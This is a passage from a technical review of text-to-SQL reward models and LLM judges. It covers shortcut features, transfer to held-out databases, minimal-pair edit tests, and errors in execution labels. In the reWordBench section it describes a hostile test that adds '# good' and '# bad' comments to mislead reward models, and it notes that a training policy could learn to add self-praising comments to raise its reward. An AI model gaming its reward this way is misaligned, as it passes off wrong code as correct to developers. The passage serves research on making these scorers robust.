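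Accuracy would level off like this if the scorer overrated certain wrong queries, because each extra candidate could be one of them. But it would also level off with a scorer that had no such bias. If the first eight candidates for a question are all wrong, the next 24 probably include only a few correct ones, which are hard to pick out. Some of those may also be false positives that return the right rows by luck, in which case the scorer is right to pass them over. Accuracy also never drops much as candidates are added, unlike on the coded databases in the invented example. If the reward model has a harmful shortcut, its other abilities outweigh the damage to overall accuracy.

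### What the "SQL-only" prompt contains

Tritto and colleagues also varied the reward model's input, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model. Their "SQL-only" prompt did best, at 68.19%. Adding the rows that the query returned gave 67.73%, and a longer prompt with instructions, the query and the rows gave 66.72%. A "data-only" prompt, with the rows but not the query, gave 66.75%.

The SQL-only prompt printed in the paper's appendix contains the schema, the question and the query, and leaves out only the returned rows, although the main text says that it "includes only the query". The experiment therefore tests whether query results help, and it offers no evidence that the model ignores the question. Had the prompt left out the question, the result would have been the clearest evidence of a shortcut in any of these studies, since nobody can tell whether a query answers a question without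 knowing the question.

Adding result rows to the SQL led to about seven fewer correct answers out of 1,534, too small a drop to conclude that the rows do harm. The rows did not help overall, although they can be useful evidence. In the college example, a count of 0 is a good reason to doubt the 'female' query. The data-only reward model never received the query's text, so it could not respond to literals, column names or joins, but it still achieved two-thirds of the SQL-only model's gain over a single candidate. Overlap between the query and the question cannot explain that result, though the SQL-only model may have made its own gain in a different way.

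Model size made little difference. With OmniSQL as the base model, accuracy was 68.90% at 7 billion parameters, 69.23% at 14 billion and 68.19% at 32 billion. A larger model should be better at working out what a query computes, so something else seems to limit these scorers. They may lack necessary information. *DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling an inner join from a left join requires records without a match in the other table, and that a small sample of rows probably contains none. Reading the query more carefully cannot make up for those missing records.

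The training method mattered more than size. When Tritto and colleagues replaced the Yes/No answer with a separate classification output, trained with binary cross-entropy on the same data, accuracy fell to 66.95%, the same as majority voting. This does not follow from the theory, since both methods reward any feature that separates correct queries from wrong ones. But the versions also differ in that the Yes/No version's loss covers the prompt text as well, and its answer comes from the model's existing output layer instead of a new one.

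### Known and held-out databases compared

In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) measured how much worse trained scorers perform on new databases. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions from eight databases, and Richardson labeled the queries by execution match. Richardson trained four scorers on these 6,400 examples. To test transfer, Richardson trained each scorer on seven databases and tested it on the eighth, repeated this with each database held out, and averaged the eight AUROCs. Richardson compared the scorers with GPT-4o, used as a judge without fine-tuning.

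| Scorer | AUROC, known databases | AUROC, held-out databases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on embeddings, log-probability and self-consistency | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuned text encoder (ModernBERT) | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.766 | 0.659 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | – | 0.710 |

Richardson regards the drop of 0.11 to 0.14 as consistent with reliance on "schema-specific surface regularities", but part of it may come from how the AUROCs were averaged. GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.770 when Richardson pools the questions from all eight databases, and 0.710 as an average over separate databases. Pooling also compares correct queries on one database with wrong queries on another, so a scorer gets credit for recognising which databases are easy. Richardson does not say which method produced the figures for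 known databases. If they are pooled, and pooling raises the trained scorers' AUROCs as much as GPT-4o's, then pooling accounts for about half the drop.

The eight queries for one question are often alike, and some are identical. If Richardson put some of them in the training data and others in the test data, a scorer could do well on known databases by memorizing the question. Richardson does not say whether the eight were kept together.

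The classifier in the first row is another reason for caution, because its performance fell as much as the smaller Qwen model's. Two of its inputs, log-probability and self-consistency, measure how confident GPT-4o-mini was in its query, not whether the query shares words with the question. The classifier's embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, may have let it recognise databases, but the similar loss suggests that the drop has causes other than a language model's tendency to favour matching words.

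The comparison with GPT-4o on held-out databases avoids these problems, because Richardson averaged all five figures in the last column in the same way. The trained scorers are 0.04 to 0.05 behind GPT-4o, which beat both of the fine-tuned scorers that Richardson plotted on all eight databases. If GPT-4o and one of those scorers were evenly matched, GPT-4o would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning on all eight. The gap is therefore probably real, but it is much smaller than the drop from known to held-out databases. GPT-4o is also a far larger model, and its training data may have included BIRD's public questions.

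The trained scorers are useful on databases they have seen. One test used a system that declines to answer when the score is too low, with a target of at most 20% wrong answers. The system could answer 21% of questions with the first classifier as its scorer and 9% with GPT-4o. An organisation with one database and plenty of labelled queries may be happy for its scorer to learn that database's peculiarities.

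### Attempts to close the gap

Richardson tried several ways to improve transfer.

| Change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None: fine-tuned on BIRD, tested on a held-out BIRD database | 0.659 |
| Add Spider's 20 databases to the training data | 0.682 |
| Increase the model to 7 billion parameters | 0.662 |
| Train on a stronger judge's verdicts | 0.653 |
| Train on its verdicts and explanations | 0.564 |
| Train on BIRD, test on Spider | 0.713 |
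| Train on Spider, test on BIRD | 0.672 |

Richardson concludes that none of these changes closed the gap. Adding databases narrowed it by nearly half, from 0.051 to 0.028, while using a larger model had almost no effect. This pattern fits the theory, since databases on which a shortcut fails can weaken it, while more examples of the same kind cannot remove it. The pattern would also fit if the scorer simply benefits from seeing more kinds of schema. Richardson gives no confidence intervals, and a difference of 0.023 could be partly chance.

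The scorer trained on BIRD had an AUROC of 0.713 on Spider, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.712, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that trained scorers fail to transfer. GPT-4o's figure comes from 490 questions over 20 databases, with one query per question. Richardson describes no other Spider data, so both scorers were probably tested on the same questions. It is less clear whether the trained scorer rated one query per question or all eight, and whether Richardson pooled its results. If the two tests match, a small scorer trained on eight BIRD databases did as well as GPT-4o on 20 databases from another benchmark.

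When trained on Spider and tested on BIRD, the scorer reached 0.672, while GPT-4o reached 0.710 or 0.770, depending on the averaging. A scorer trained on Spider therefore does worse than GPT-4o on BIRD, while one trained on BIRD may not do worse than GPT-4o on Spider. The shortcut account predicts this asymmetry, since matching column names to the question should work better with Spider's plain-word names than with BIRD's untidier tables. But the Spider data is also smaller and easier, with 62% of the queries correct compared with 45% for BIRD, and either difference could make it worse for training.

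### Judges without SQL training

Richardson also tested LLM judges on the query that GPT-4o-mini wrote most often for each of the 800 BIRD questions. Pooled over all databases, the AUROC was 0.724 for GPT-4o-mini itself, 0.770 for GPT-4o and 0.776 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Self-consistency, measured here as the number of identical queries among the eight samples, reached 0.675 without a judge. The judges are less reliable when a stronger model writes the queries. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC fell to 0.677 on queries by GPT-4.1-mini.

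Combining GPT-4o and Claude gave 0.822, the best result in the study. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.43, so each judge caught errors that the other missed. Richardson fitted the combination on labels from the same eight databases, but a weighted sum of two scores has too few parameters to memorize much about a schema. The 0.822 is a pooled figure, so it should be compared with GPT-4o's 0.770 rather than the trained scorers' 0.66. Combining judges also cannot correct an error that both make. For example, both might prefer 'female' to 'F' because neither can look up what a column contains.

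One experiment varied the judge's inputs, which gives some evidence on whether it reasons about queries or matches words. With only the question and the query, the judge scored 0.692. Adding the schema barely changed the score (0.688), and adding BIRD's explanations of terms and stored values raised it to 0.724. That last score is the same as GPT-4o-mini's, so the experiment probably used that model and not the stronger GPT-4o.

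Richardson infers that the judge reasons about whether the query answers the question instead of consulting the schema, but a judge that matched words would not need the schema either. Without the schema, a judge could reason that `COUNT(*)` after a join might count a student twice. It could also approve the SUM query because the column name `female_students` looks right. A minimal pair that renames the column would help separate these explanations.

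GPT-4o's results by question type provide better evidence of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.813 on the 137 questions that require arithmetic, such as ratios and percentages. A query that divides by the wrong total often uses the same columns as the correct one, so matching column names would be little help. GPT-4o did much worse on questions that require GROUP BY, with an AUROC of 0.609 compared with 0.651 for self-consistency.

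When an explanation gives the stored value, a scorer can also check a copied literal against it. All of Richardson's trained scorers received these explanations, so a value copied from their input is often right even when a column holds codes. This makes the experiment a milder test of the copying shortcut than the college database would be.

### One query per question

Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSQL*, tested GradeSQL-7B on 1,521 generated queries for the 11 databases in BIRD's development set, about one query for each question. Its AUROC was 0.58. It was below 0.5 on three databases: Student Club (0.47), Debit Card Specializing (0.46) and Superhero (0.37).

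The underlying counts can be calculated from the precision and recall that Shukla and colleagues give for each database. By those counts, GradeSQL-7B accepted 60% of the correct queries and 46% of the wrong ones. It classified 57.5% of all queries correctly, compared with the 57.3% it would have got right by accepting every query.

The AUROC of 0.58 may be compatible with the five-point gain in best-of-N on the same databases. With one query per question, AUROC mostly measures whether a correct query for one question scores higher than a wrong query for another. If GradeSQL-7B is the version trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates for each question, its training did not require scores to be comparable across questions. The test queries may also have come from a different model than its training queries, which were all written by OmniSQL-7B. Shukla and colleagues do not name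 the model they used. An AUROC of 0.58 is a poor basis for deciding whether to show a user an answer, but it is only weak evidence of how well the model chooses among candidates for the same question.

A harmful shortcut would make a model score wrong queries above correct ones, and the Superhero result comes closest to that in these studies. The model accepted 61 of 98 correct queries (62%) and 22 of 31 wrong ones (71%). With so few wrong queries, the AUROC is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.49. Superhero also has the lowest AUROC of the 11 databases, and the most extreme of several noisy results usually overstates the true effect. Nobody has reported what the 22 wrong queries that the model accepted have in common. They might contain copied literals, or their questions might be worded like the training data.

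Shukla and colleagues also gave GradeSQL-7B the 1,534 reference queries, and it accepted only 62.8% of them. Some rejections may be justified, because reference queries contain mistakes. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Dataset Quality Assessment*, warn that defects in such datasets may distort both evaluation and fine-tuning. But the model accepted correct generated queries at almost the same rate, so overall it did not favor the human-written ones.

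On the Superhero database, GradeSQL-7B accepted 103 of the 129 reference queries. It accepted only 61 of the 98 generated queries that returned the same rows as the reference. Assuming one generated query per question, as the matching total of 129 suggests, the other 31 questions account for at most 31 of the accepted references, so at least 72 belong to the 98 questions with a correct generated query. On at least 11 questions, then, the model accepted the reference and rejected another query that returned the same rows. Its score therefore depends on how a query is written. This may be a fault, or the model may have correctly rejected some generated queries that returned the right rows by luck.

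### A scorer that shows its features

Shukla and colleagues built TraceSQL as an alternative whose decisions people can inspect. It describes each query by 67 features. Language models supply most of them, such as whether the question is ambiguous and whether the filters match the request. Ten others record only whether the query contains a given element, such as a join or a LIMIT clause. A small classifier of seven decision trees turns the features into a score. Shukla and colleagues trained it on 2,000 of GradeSQL's labelled queries, one correct and one wrong for each of 1,000 questions. Its AUROC was 0.64 on the 1,521 test queries and 0.63 on Superhero. Because TraceSQL was trained on GradeSQL's labels, the labels alone do not explain GradeSQL-7B's AUROC of 0.37.

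The researchers tested how much each feature matters by shuffling its values among the queries and measuring how far AUROC fell. The presence of DISTINCT mattered most (0.034), followed by the presence of LIMIT (0.034), the presence of an aggregation such as COUNT or SUM (0.033), and a language model's general check for problems in how the query fits the question and schema (0.032). They measured these drops on the training queries, where the classifier's AUROC was only 0.652, so a drop of 0.034 is more than a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

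DISTINCT does not make a query correct. In the college example, the reference query needs it, but the correct query with IN does not. TraceSQL records only whether the word is present, not whether the question calls for it, so this feature fits the definition of a shortcut. It is not surface overlap, because it involves no shared names or literals. The measurements do not show whether DISTINCT raised or lowered the score, and they describe only TraceSQL's trees. GradeSQL-7B trained on data from the same collection as TraceSQL, so it could have learned the same cue, but nobody has checked whether it did.

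This shortcut still worked on the held-out databases, where TraceSQL's AUROC was 0.645, compared with 0.652 on its training queries. DISTINCT means the same thing in every database, so if a benchmark's questions call for it in similar ways throughout, it will predict correctness about equally well in all of them. Holding out databases can reveal only shortcuts whose usefulness changes from one database to another. Copying a literal is probably one of these, but a pattern common to all of BIRD's questions is not.

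In one of TraceSQL's mistakes, the candidate query looked right on every visible feature but failed execution match. The question was about the top three drivers in the 2017 Chinese Grand Prix and their points. The candidate joined the race, results and driver tables, filtered for the race, sorted by points and kept three rows. A language model gave it full marks for matching the request, and TraceSQL put the probability that it was correct at 0.572. Shukla and colleagues do not identify the error, so the query may have a real fault, or it may differ from the reference only in something like its choice of output columns.

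### Looking for word matching directly

None of these studies varied only the overlap between a query and its question. The closest measurement is Richardson's schema-relevance score, which is the average embedding similarity between the question and the tables and columns in the query. Its AUROC for predicting correctness on the 800 BIRD questions was only 0.553.

The relevance of the chosen names hardly differed between correct and wrong queries, which counts against one version of the shortcut. Richardson's error analysis suggests that relevance was similar because GPT-4o-mini usually found suitable tables and columns but often got the computation wrong. It correctly answered 28% of questions that require arithmetic, compared with 45% overall. The number of joins made little difference, with accuracy at 48% for no joins and 45% for three or more.

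However, the score leaves out literals, so it provides no evidence about copied values. It also averages over all the names in a query, which could hide the effect of a single misleading column name such as female_students. And because it compares queries for different questions, it may miss differences between candidates for the same question.

In *CAPER*, Ban, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model can find the mistake in a wrong query. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on execution labels alone, then had it rank the clauses of failed queries by how likely each was to be at fault. It put the faulty clause first 25.93% of the time, compared with 25.90% for random choice. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of the same size that they only prompted to look for the error, found it 82.78% of the time.

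If the reward model's score depended on what makes a query wrong, we might expect it to single out the faulty clause. Its failure to do so is consistent with a score based on the general look of the query, and the prompted model's success suggests that the task was not too hard for a model of that size. But a model trained only to score finished queries has had no practice in rating separate clauses, so part of the failure may come from the unfamiliar task. The reward model was also unreliable on whole queries. When it chose among eight candidates from commercial models, its accuracy was often close to that of majority voting or below it.

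## Controlled edits: changing names and values while holding meaning fixed

AUROC can drop on new databases for many reasons, because many things change at once. A controlled edit changes only one thing, producing a minimal pair. The tester takes a query the scorer has already rated, changes either how it looks or what it computes, and scores it again. A sound scorer gives the same score when only the surface changes and a lower score when the edit makes a correct query wrong.

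### Seven edits to the college queries

The table lists three harmless edits to the reference query from the college example, one harmless edit to the wrong query that sums female_students, and three edits that make the correct query wrong.

| Edit | What changes | Result before | Result after | Score should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a column | `sex_cd` becomes `gender_cd` in schema and query | 3 | 3 | Stay |
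| Store the full word | 'F' becomes 'female' in data and query | 3 | 3 | Stay |
| Replace the join | The query uses `IN` and a subquery | 3 | 3 | Stay |
| Rename the tempting column | `female_students` becomes `women_per_course` in schema and SUM query | 4 | 4 | Stay |
| Swap the literal | 'F' becomes 'female' in the query only | 3 | 0 | Fall |
| Drop DISTINCT | `COUNT(DISTINCT id)` becomes `COUNT(id)` | 3 | 4 | Fall |
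| Join on the wrong key | `student_id = id` becomes `course_id = id` | 3 | 0 | Fall |

Renaming the tempting column is the most direct test for a shortcut. A synonym such as women_per_course makes a fairer test than n_f, the name suggested earlier, because n_f also hides what the column contains, which might reasonably lead a careful scorer to trust the query less.

Storing the full word and swapping the literal both produce a query that filters on 'female', and only the data differs. A reward model that receives just the question, schema and query therefore gets identical input in both cases. It should keep its score in the first case and lower it in the second, but it cannot do both, so it must fail at least one. The pair is a fair test only when the input includes sample values, though without them it still shows whether the model keeps or lowers its score.

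The tester also has to confirm that each edit preserves or changes the query's meaning as intended. As *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) explains, two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every database. A single database on which the results differ therefore proves that an edit changes the meaning, as the college rows do for the last three edits. Proving that an edit preserves the meaning is harder. Renaming is safe as long as the new name is not already in use, but replacing the join is safe only if every student has a unique id, since one version counts ids and the other counts rows. Automatic provers can certify equivalence for a limited part of SQL. Other tools search small databases for a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that the queries are equivalent.

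A language model asked to write the harmless versions can change the query's meaning by mistake. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study in which about a third of more than 3,100 rewrites proposed by language models returned different results from the original queries. Running both versions on hidden copies of the database, as Rai and colleagues do for training rewards, would catch many such mistakes.

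A larger test set can draw on *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which lists common ways queries can differ in form but not in meaning, including join syntax, duplicate handling and existence checks. It also lists common sources of differences in meaning, such as join conditions, filters and the use of DISTINCT. Software can also generate the harmful edits. *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (2026) describes a tool that alters queries from BIRD and Spider using twelve established rules for changing SELECT statements. Some altered queries will still be equivalent to the originals, so each altered query needs a database on which it and its original return different results.

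### Why the test needs two measures

Let r(x, y) be the score for query y given input x, which includes the question and the schema. The first measure is the average size of the score change under harmless edits,

C = average of | r(x, y) − r(x′, y′) |,

where x′ and y′ are the edited versions. Scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no fixed unit, so a tester should divide C by the spread of the model's scores over ordinary candidates. The second measure is the share of harmful edits that lower the score,

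S = share of harmful edits for which r(x, y′) < r(x, y).

A perfect scorer has C = 0 and S = 100%. The table gives both measures for four simple scorers on the seven college edits. When an edit changes the schema or data, the reference query changes to match.

| Scorer | C, four harmless edits | S, three harmful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every query | 0 | 0% |
| Share of question words in the query | 0.25 | 0% |
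| Share of reference tokens in the query | 0.08 | 100% |
| Execution match | 0 | 100% |

Neither C nor S is enough alone. A scorer that gives every query the same score gets a perfect C. Scoring by overlap with the reference lowers the score for every harmful edit, but only by 1/16, because each edit affects one of the reference's 16 tokens. The harmless switch to IN lowers the score by 5/16, so in best-of-N this scorer would rank any of the three broken queries above the correct one with IN. Nair and colleagues make a similar point about Reasoning-SQL, where the reward for shared word sequences is nearly the same for right and wrong join conditions because they differ by so few tokens.

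Scoring by overlap with the question fails differently. Swapping the literal raises the score from 2/3 to 1, and the other two harmful edits leave it unchanged. Because C ignores whether a score rises or falls, a tester should also report whether harmless edits that add question words tend to raise the score. Only that pattern would suggest that the scorer rewards overlap, since scores can also be unstable for other reasons.

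LLM judges can give different verdicts on the same input, so the tester should also score each unedited query several times and subtract that variation from C. The rest of the prompt must stay fixed too. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed only the wording around pairs of code samples. On one task, choosing the better of two generated tests, a distraction in the prompt cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

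### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have tested a trained SQL reward model by changing names or literal values in queries. In the closest test, by Shukla and colleagues, GradeSQL-7B sometimes accepted a reference query but rejected another that returned the same rows. They did not control how those queries differed.

The existing experiments tested models that write SQL, reward models for other kinds of text and code, and general models acting as judges. Most of the scorers tested changed their scores after some edits that preserved meaning, so a SQL reward model probably would too. The experiments do not show how large the effect would be for SQL. They also do not show that a copied literal or a matching column name would raise the score, because none of the experiments on scorers isolates the effect of wording shared between a query and its question.

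### Synonyms and models that write SQL

Text-to-SQL researchers have long known that matching words is an unreliable way to find columns. A generator that relies on these matches, as TypeSQL did, can connect "female students" to the students table or to the column female_students. If the question is "How many women have signed up?", no word matches anything in the college schema, so the generator loses its main evidence for choosing a column, even though the meaning is the same.

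The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes SQL2NL, a test that produces such questions automatically. It gives a language model the reference query and a description of the schema and asks for varied questions that avoid the schema's names. Software then checks that each new question is close in meaning to the original, and people review a sample. The "robustness gap" is the drop in execution accuracy from the original questions to the reworded ones.

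The same method would suit a reward model. The tester could keep all five college queries fixed, reword the question and check whether the ranking changes. This avoids doubt about whether an edit to the SQL changed its meaning, though an automatic check can miss a small change in the question's meaning. But a large robustness gap in a generator doesn't imply an equally large one in a scorer, because the generator has to find the right column among many, while the scorer only has to recognise that a column already in the query fits.

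### Reward models under edited code

In the closest experiment on trained reward models, *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to pairs of a better and a worse answer from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They then measured how often ten leading reward models still preferred the better answer.

One edit, minification, shortens the variable names in a Python program and removes unnecessary spaces without changing what the program does. Wu and colleagues applied it to both programs in each pair, so the ranking should have stayed the same. Of the ten models, five lost one or two percentage points of accuracy, three lost seven to nine, one fell from 80% to 62%, and one gained three points.

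These losses are modest for most models, but scores can change a lot with little effect on ranking accuracy. Seven of the ten models ranked at least 93% of the unedited Python pairs correctly, so many pairs were probably easy, and a score on an easy pair can change a lot before the order does. Wu and colleagues also found that some edits changed the raw scores substantially but had little effect on rankings.

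Comments had a much larger effect. When Wu and colleagues wrote "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one, accuracy fell by 35 to 86 points, and eight of the ten models preferred the wrong program more often than the correct one. Ordinary programs do not carry such labels, so this is a hostile test. But SQL allows comments, and a policy in training could learn to add comments praising its own code if they raised its reward.

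The example most like a copied literal comes from mathematics. In RewardBench, every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy for nine of the ten models, in one case from 95% to 73%. The format is a shortcut because it correlates with correctness in the data but does not make an answer correct. Wu and colleagues think the models have overfitted to these formats.

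They also tried a remedy. For each answer y with a human rating s, they had a language model write a paraphrase ỹ, and trained a reward model to minimise

(r(x, y) − s)² + α( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²,

with α = 10. The second term penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The training data consisted of general conversations, yet the benefit extended to code and mathematics, where the average loss of accuracy under edits shrank from 20.7 to 15.8 points. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the penalty, brought it down only to 18.2. On open-ended chat the penalty roughly halved the loss, from 15.3 to 7.9 points. It also cost some accuracy on unedited answers, which fell from 86.6% to 84.9% for code and mathematics and from 93.6% to 90.5% for chat.

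The penalty acts on C and does not directly improve S. It could backfire in SQL, because a paraphrase that accidentally drops DISTINCT would teach the model to ignore DISTINCT. Developers would need to check that each paraphrase preserves the query's meaning before training on it.

Newer reward models seem less susceptible to bias, though not immune to it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports an average bias susceptibility score of 11.4 for Skywork-Reward-V2, compared with 20.6 for its predecessor, which Wu and colleagues tested. These scores are for general answers, not SQL.

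Models that compare two programs have the same weakness, which matters for scorers like Weng and colleagues' graph model. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tested detectors trained to recognise programs that do the same thing. Of 25 combinations of detector and dataset with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 90%, 21 lost at least 10 points when the researchers applied all their behaviour-preserving rewrites together. Some of these detectors work on syntax trees or graphs, so comparing structure instead of text does not by itself solve the problem.

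### Judges of ordinary code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested general models that judge whether a program solves a task. They collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong solution per problem, and edited the solutions in six ways that left their behaviour unchanged.

The largest drop for GPT-4o came from comments that described a different task. Adding these comments to correct Java programs lowered the share that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%, a drop of 26.7 percentage points. This drop measures the effect of misleading descriptions and has little to do with names.

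Renaming had a smaller effect. Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random strings of 24 letters. GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs hardly changed, but its accuracy on wrong ones fell by 2 to 8 points in the four languages with detailed results, as it accepted more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on wrong programs fell by 8 to 13 points. This is surprising because a judge that relied on familiar words should have accepted fewer programs once the names were meaningless.

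Length may explain part of this. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, one-letter names made the judge stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Adding eight unused functions also lowered its accuracy on wrong programs from 63.5% to 46.7%. In SQL tests, replacement names should therefore be about as long as the originals. Otherwise a change in score could come from the query's length instead of the loss of a matching word.

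These judges date from 2024 and early 2025. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested current models on finding security flaws, using nine combinations of models and agent software, including Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code. Renaming identifiers was still highly effective at misleading them, although according to the paper, restoring meaningful names before the analysis easily undoes the effect. Finding a flaw in a large program is a different task from scoring a short query, so the result shows only that newer models still depend on names.

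Some evidence points the other way. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models trained to fill in missing code kept their predictive ability after researchers renamed identifiers and reordered operands. A model can evidently learn something about how code works and still give weight to names.

Current judges are good at noticing harmful changes, at least in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. In a test described in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed matching correct and faulty Verilog modules. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the models also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A judge can catch nearly every fault partly by rejecting many modules, so a low miss rate means little unless we also know how many correct modules the judge rejects.

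### Judges of SQL

Earlier SQL judges erred in the opposite direction. *Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?* (Singh and Bedathur, 2024) tested models on whether student answers were equivalent to the instructor's query. Its dataset, *SQLEquiQuest*, contains 307 equivalent and 192 non-equivalent answers from five university database assignments.

| Model, basic prompt | Equivalent pairs judged correctly | Non-equivalent pairs judged correctly |
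|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 98.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 45.8% |

GPT-4 looks the most balanced, but its overall accuracy is about 61%, the same as always answering "equivalent" would give. Most wrong answers to the first four assignments resembled the correct query except for small mistakes, much like the harmful edits to the college query. Because the students' mistakes were not controlled, the results do not show which kinds the models missed. These judges also had the instructor's query for comparison, which a reward model ordinarily lacks.

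Even a low error rate can cause serious trouble when a system searches for cases that trigger the errors. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (Mang et al., 2025) describes Argus, a system that looks for bugs in database software. Argus runs pairs of queries that should be equivalent and reports a bug if their results differ. It normally uses a prover to confirm that the queries are equivalent. When the researchers used GPT-5 instead of the prover, the first 20 bug reports were all false.

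One false bug report arose because GPT-5 treated an always-true filter as equivalent to `c >= c OR c < c`. The second filter drops rows where c is NULL, because SQL treats a comparison with NULL as unknown. Yet when Mang and colleagues checked 20 pairs that GPT-5 had accepted, only one was wrong. Real bugs in mature databases are so rare that even GPT-5's occasional mistakes outnumber them. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning can likewise make a scorer's rare mistakes common.

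Of ten pairs that the prover rejected, eight were in fact equivalent, compared with five of ten that GPT-5 rejected. A tester who used only prover-approved edits would have reliable pairs but would leave out many valid rewrites, probably including the more complicated ones.

Richardson's results suggest that a judge with no reference query would find it hard to detect a dropped DISTINCT. On the 123 BIRD questions whose reference query uses DISTINCT, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.779 on the 636 that involve joins. Questions that need DISTINCT may be harder in other ways. Comparing two queries for the same question that differ only in DISTINCT would rule out that explanation.

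The most relevant evidence on stored codes comes from a company's production system. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined a GPT-4o-mini judge that received the question, the schema, the query and the first ten rows of its result. They labelled 234 cases by hand, most of which the judge had flagged. The judge had rejected 148 of the 192 queries they labelled sound.

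About two-thirds of those rejections had the same cause. One column held grades from A to E as well as z. E and z were valid codes, but the judge treated them as invalid and rejected queries that returned them. Supplying stored values is therefore not enough to make a scorer handle codes correctly, because its expectations about a column may override the column's contents.

Liu and colleagues then removed the result rows from the judge's input and left the queries unchanged. The share of sound queries that the judge rejected fell from 77% to 7%, but the share of faulty queries that it accepted rose from 14% to 60%. Three other changes to the prompt had similar effects. A test using only sound queries would have shown a large improvement and missed the increase in accepted faulty queries.

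Stronger models did better in both respects. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a random sample of 200 questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.42, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.93 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.94. On the harder set of 234, the two newer models scored about 0.7.

Another of their tests comes close to a harmless edit. They took 164 questions with correct reference queries from four Spider databases and gave the judges either a short or a richer description of the same schema. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 11.0% of the queries with the short description and 15.9% with the richer one. GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 9.8% to 6.1%, and Opus 4.7's fell from 1.8% to 0.6%, a difference of about two queries.

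## Audits of the execution labels that reward models learn from

Developers usually label candidate queries by execution match rather than by hand, as Tritto and colleagues did for 82,640 candidates from BIRD's training questions. These labels can be wrong because the candidate returned the right rows by luck or because the reference query is wrong. Researchers have found both problems to be common, mostly in audits meant to improve reinforcement learning rather than reward models.

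### A lucky match in the college database

Suppose Ana drops one of her two courses, so that every student takes exactly one. The reference query still returns 3. The query that ends in `COUNT(*)` now returns 3 too, because each woman appears only once in the join. The query that adds up `female_students` also returns 3, because the class reports no longer count anyone twice. Execution match therefore labels both wrong queries correct. It still labels the third wrong query, which filters on 'female', incorrect because that query returns 0.

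The `COUNT(*)` query has the same tables, join and filter as the reference and lacks only DISTINCT. In an invented example of what a reward model could learn from this, four of ten candidates match the reference, three use `COUNT(*)`, and three filter on 'female' but otherwise match it. For each feature, the table gives its share among queries labelled correct minus its share among the rest. This gap drives the first update to the feature's weight under the Bradley–Terry loss.

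| Feature | Gap with true labels | Gap with execution labels |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on 'F' | 100% − 50% = +50 points | 100% − 0% = +100 points |
| Uses DISTINCT | 100% − 50% = +50 points | 57% − 100% = −43 points |

Execution labels reinforce the correct filter twice as strongly as they should, and the reward model starts to penalise DISTINCT. Databases in which students take several courses would correct this if the training data included enough of them.

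Lucky matches may make SQL reward models rely more on surface features, but no study has measured this. Lucky candidates are often near misses that share names, literals and joins with the reference, so a model trained on their labels could learn that these are enough. The SUM query looks nothing like the reference, but its false label could do a different kind of harm by rewarding a column name that matches the question.

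### How often wrong queries pass on one database

*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* has the best measurement of near misses. Zhong, Yu and Klein made an average of 94 "neighbor queries" from each reference query for Spider's 1,034 development questions. A neighbor differs from its reference in one respect, such as a number, a comparison operator, a column name or a missing piece of the query. On Spider's original databases, 5% of the neighbors returned the same result as their reference. After the researchers tried 1,000 random databases for each schema, less than 1% still did, and most of those were equivalent to the reference. Roughly 4% of the neighbors had therefore matched on the original databases only by chance.

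Testing on many databases instead of one lowered the measured accuracy of 21 real systems by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The average drop was 3.6 points on easy questions and 11.0 on the hardest, where one system lost 17.6. These figures don't count errors in literals, because the researchers replaced each candidate's literals with the reference's to match Spider's official scoring.

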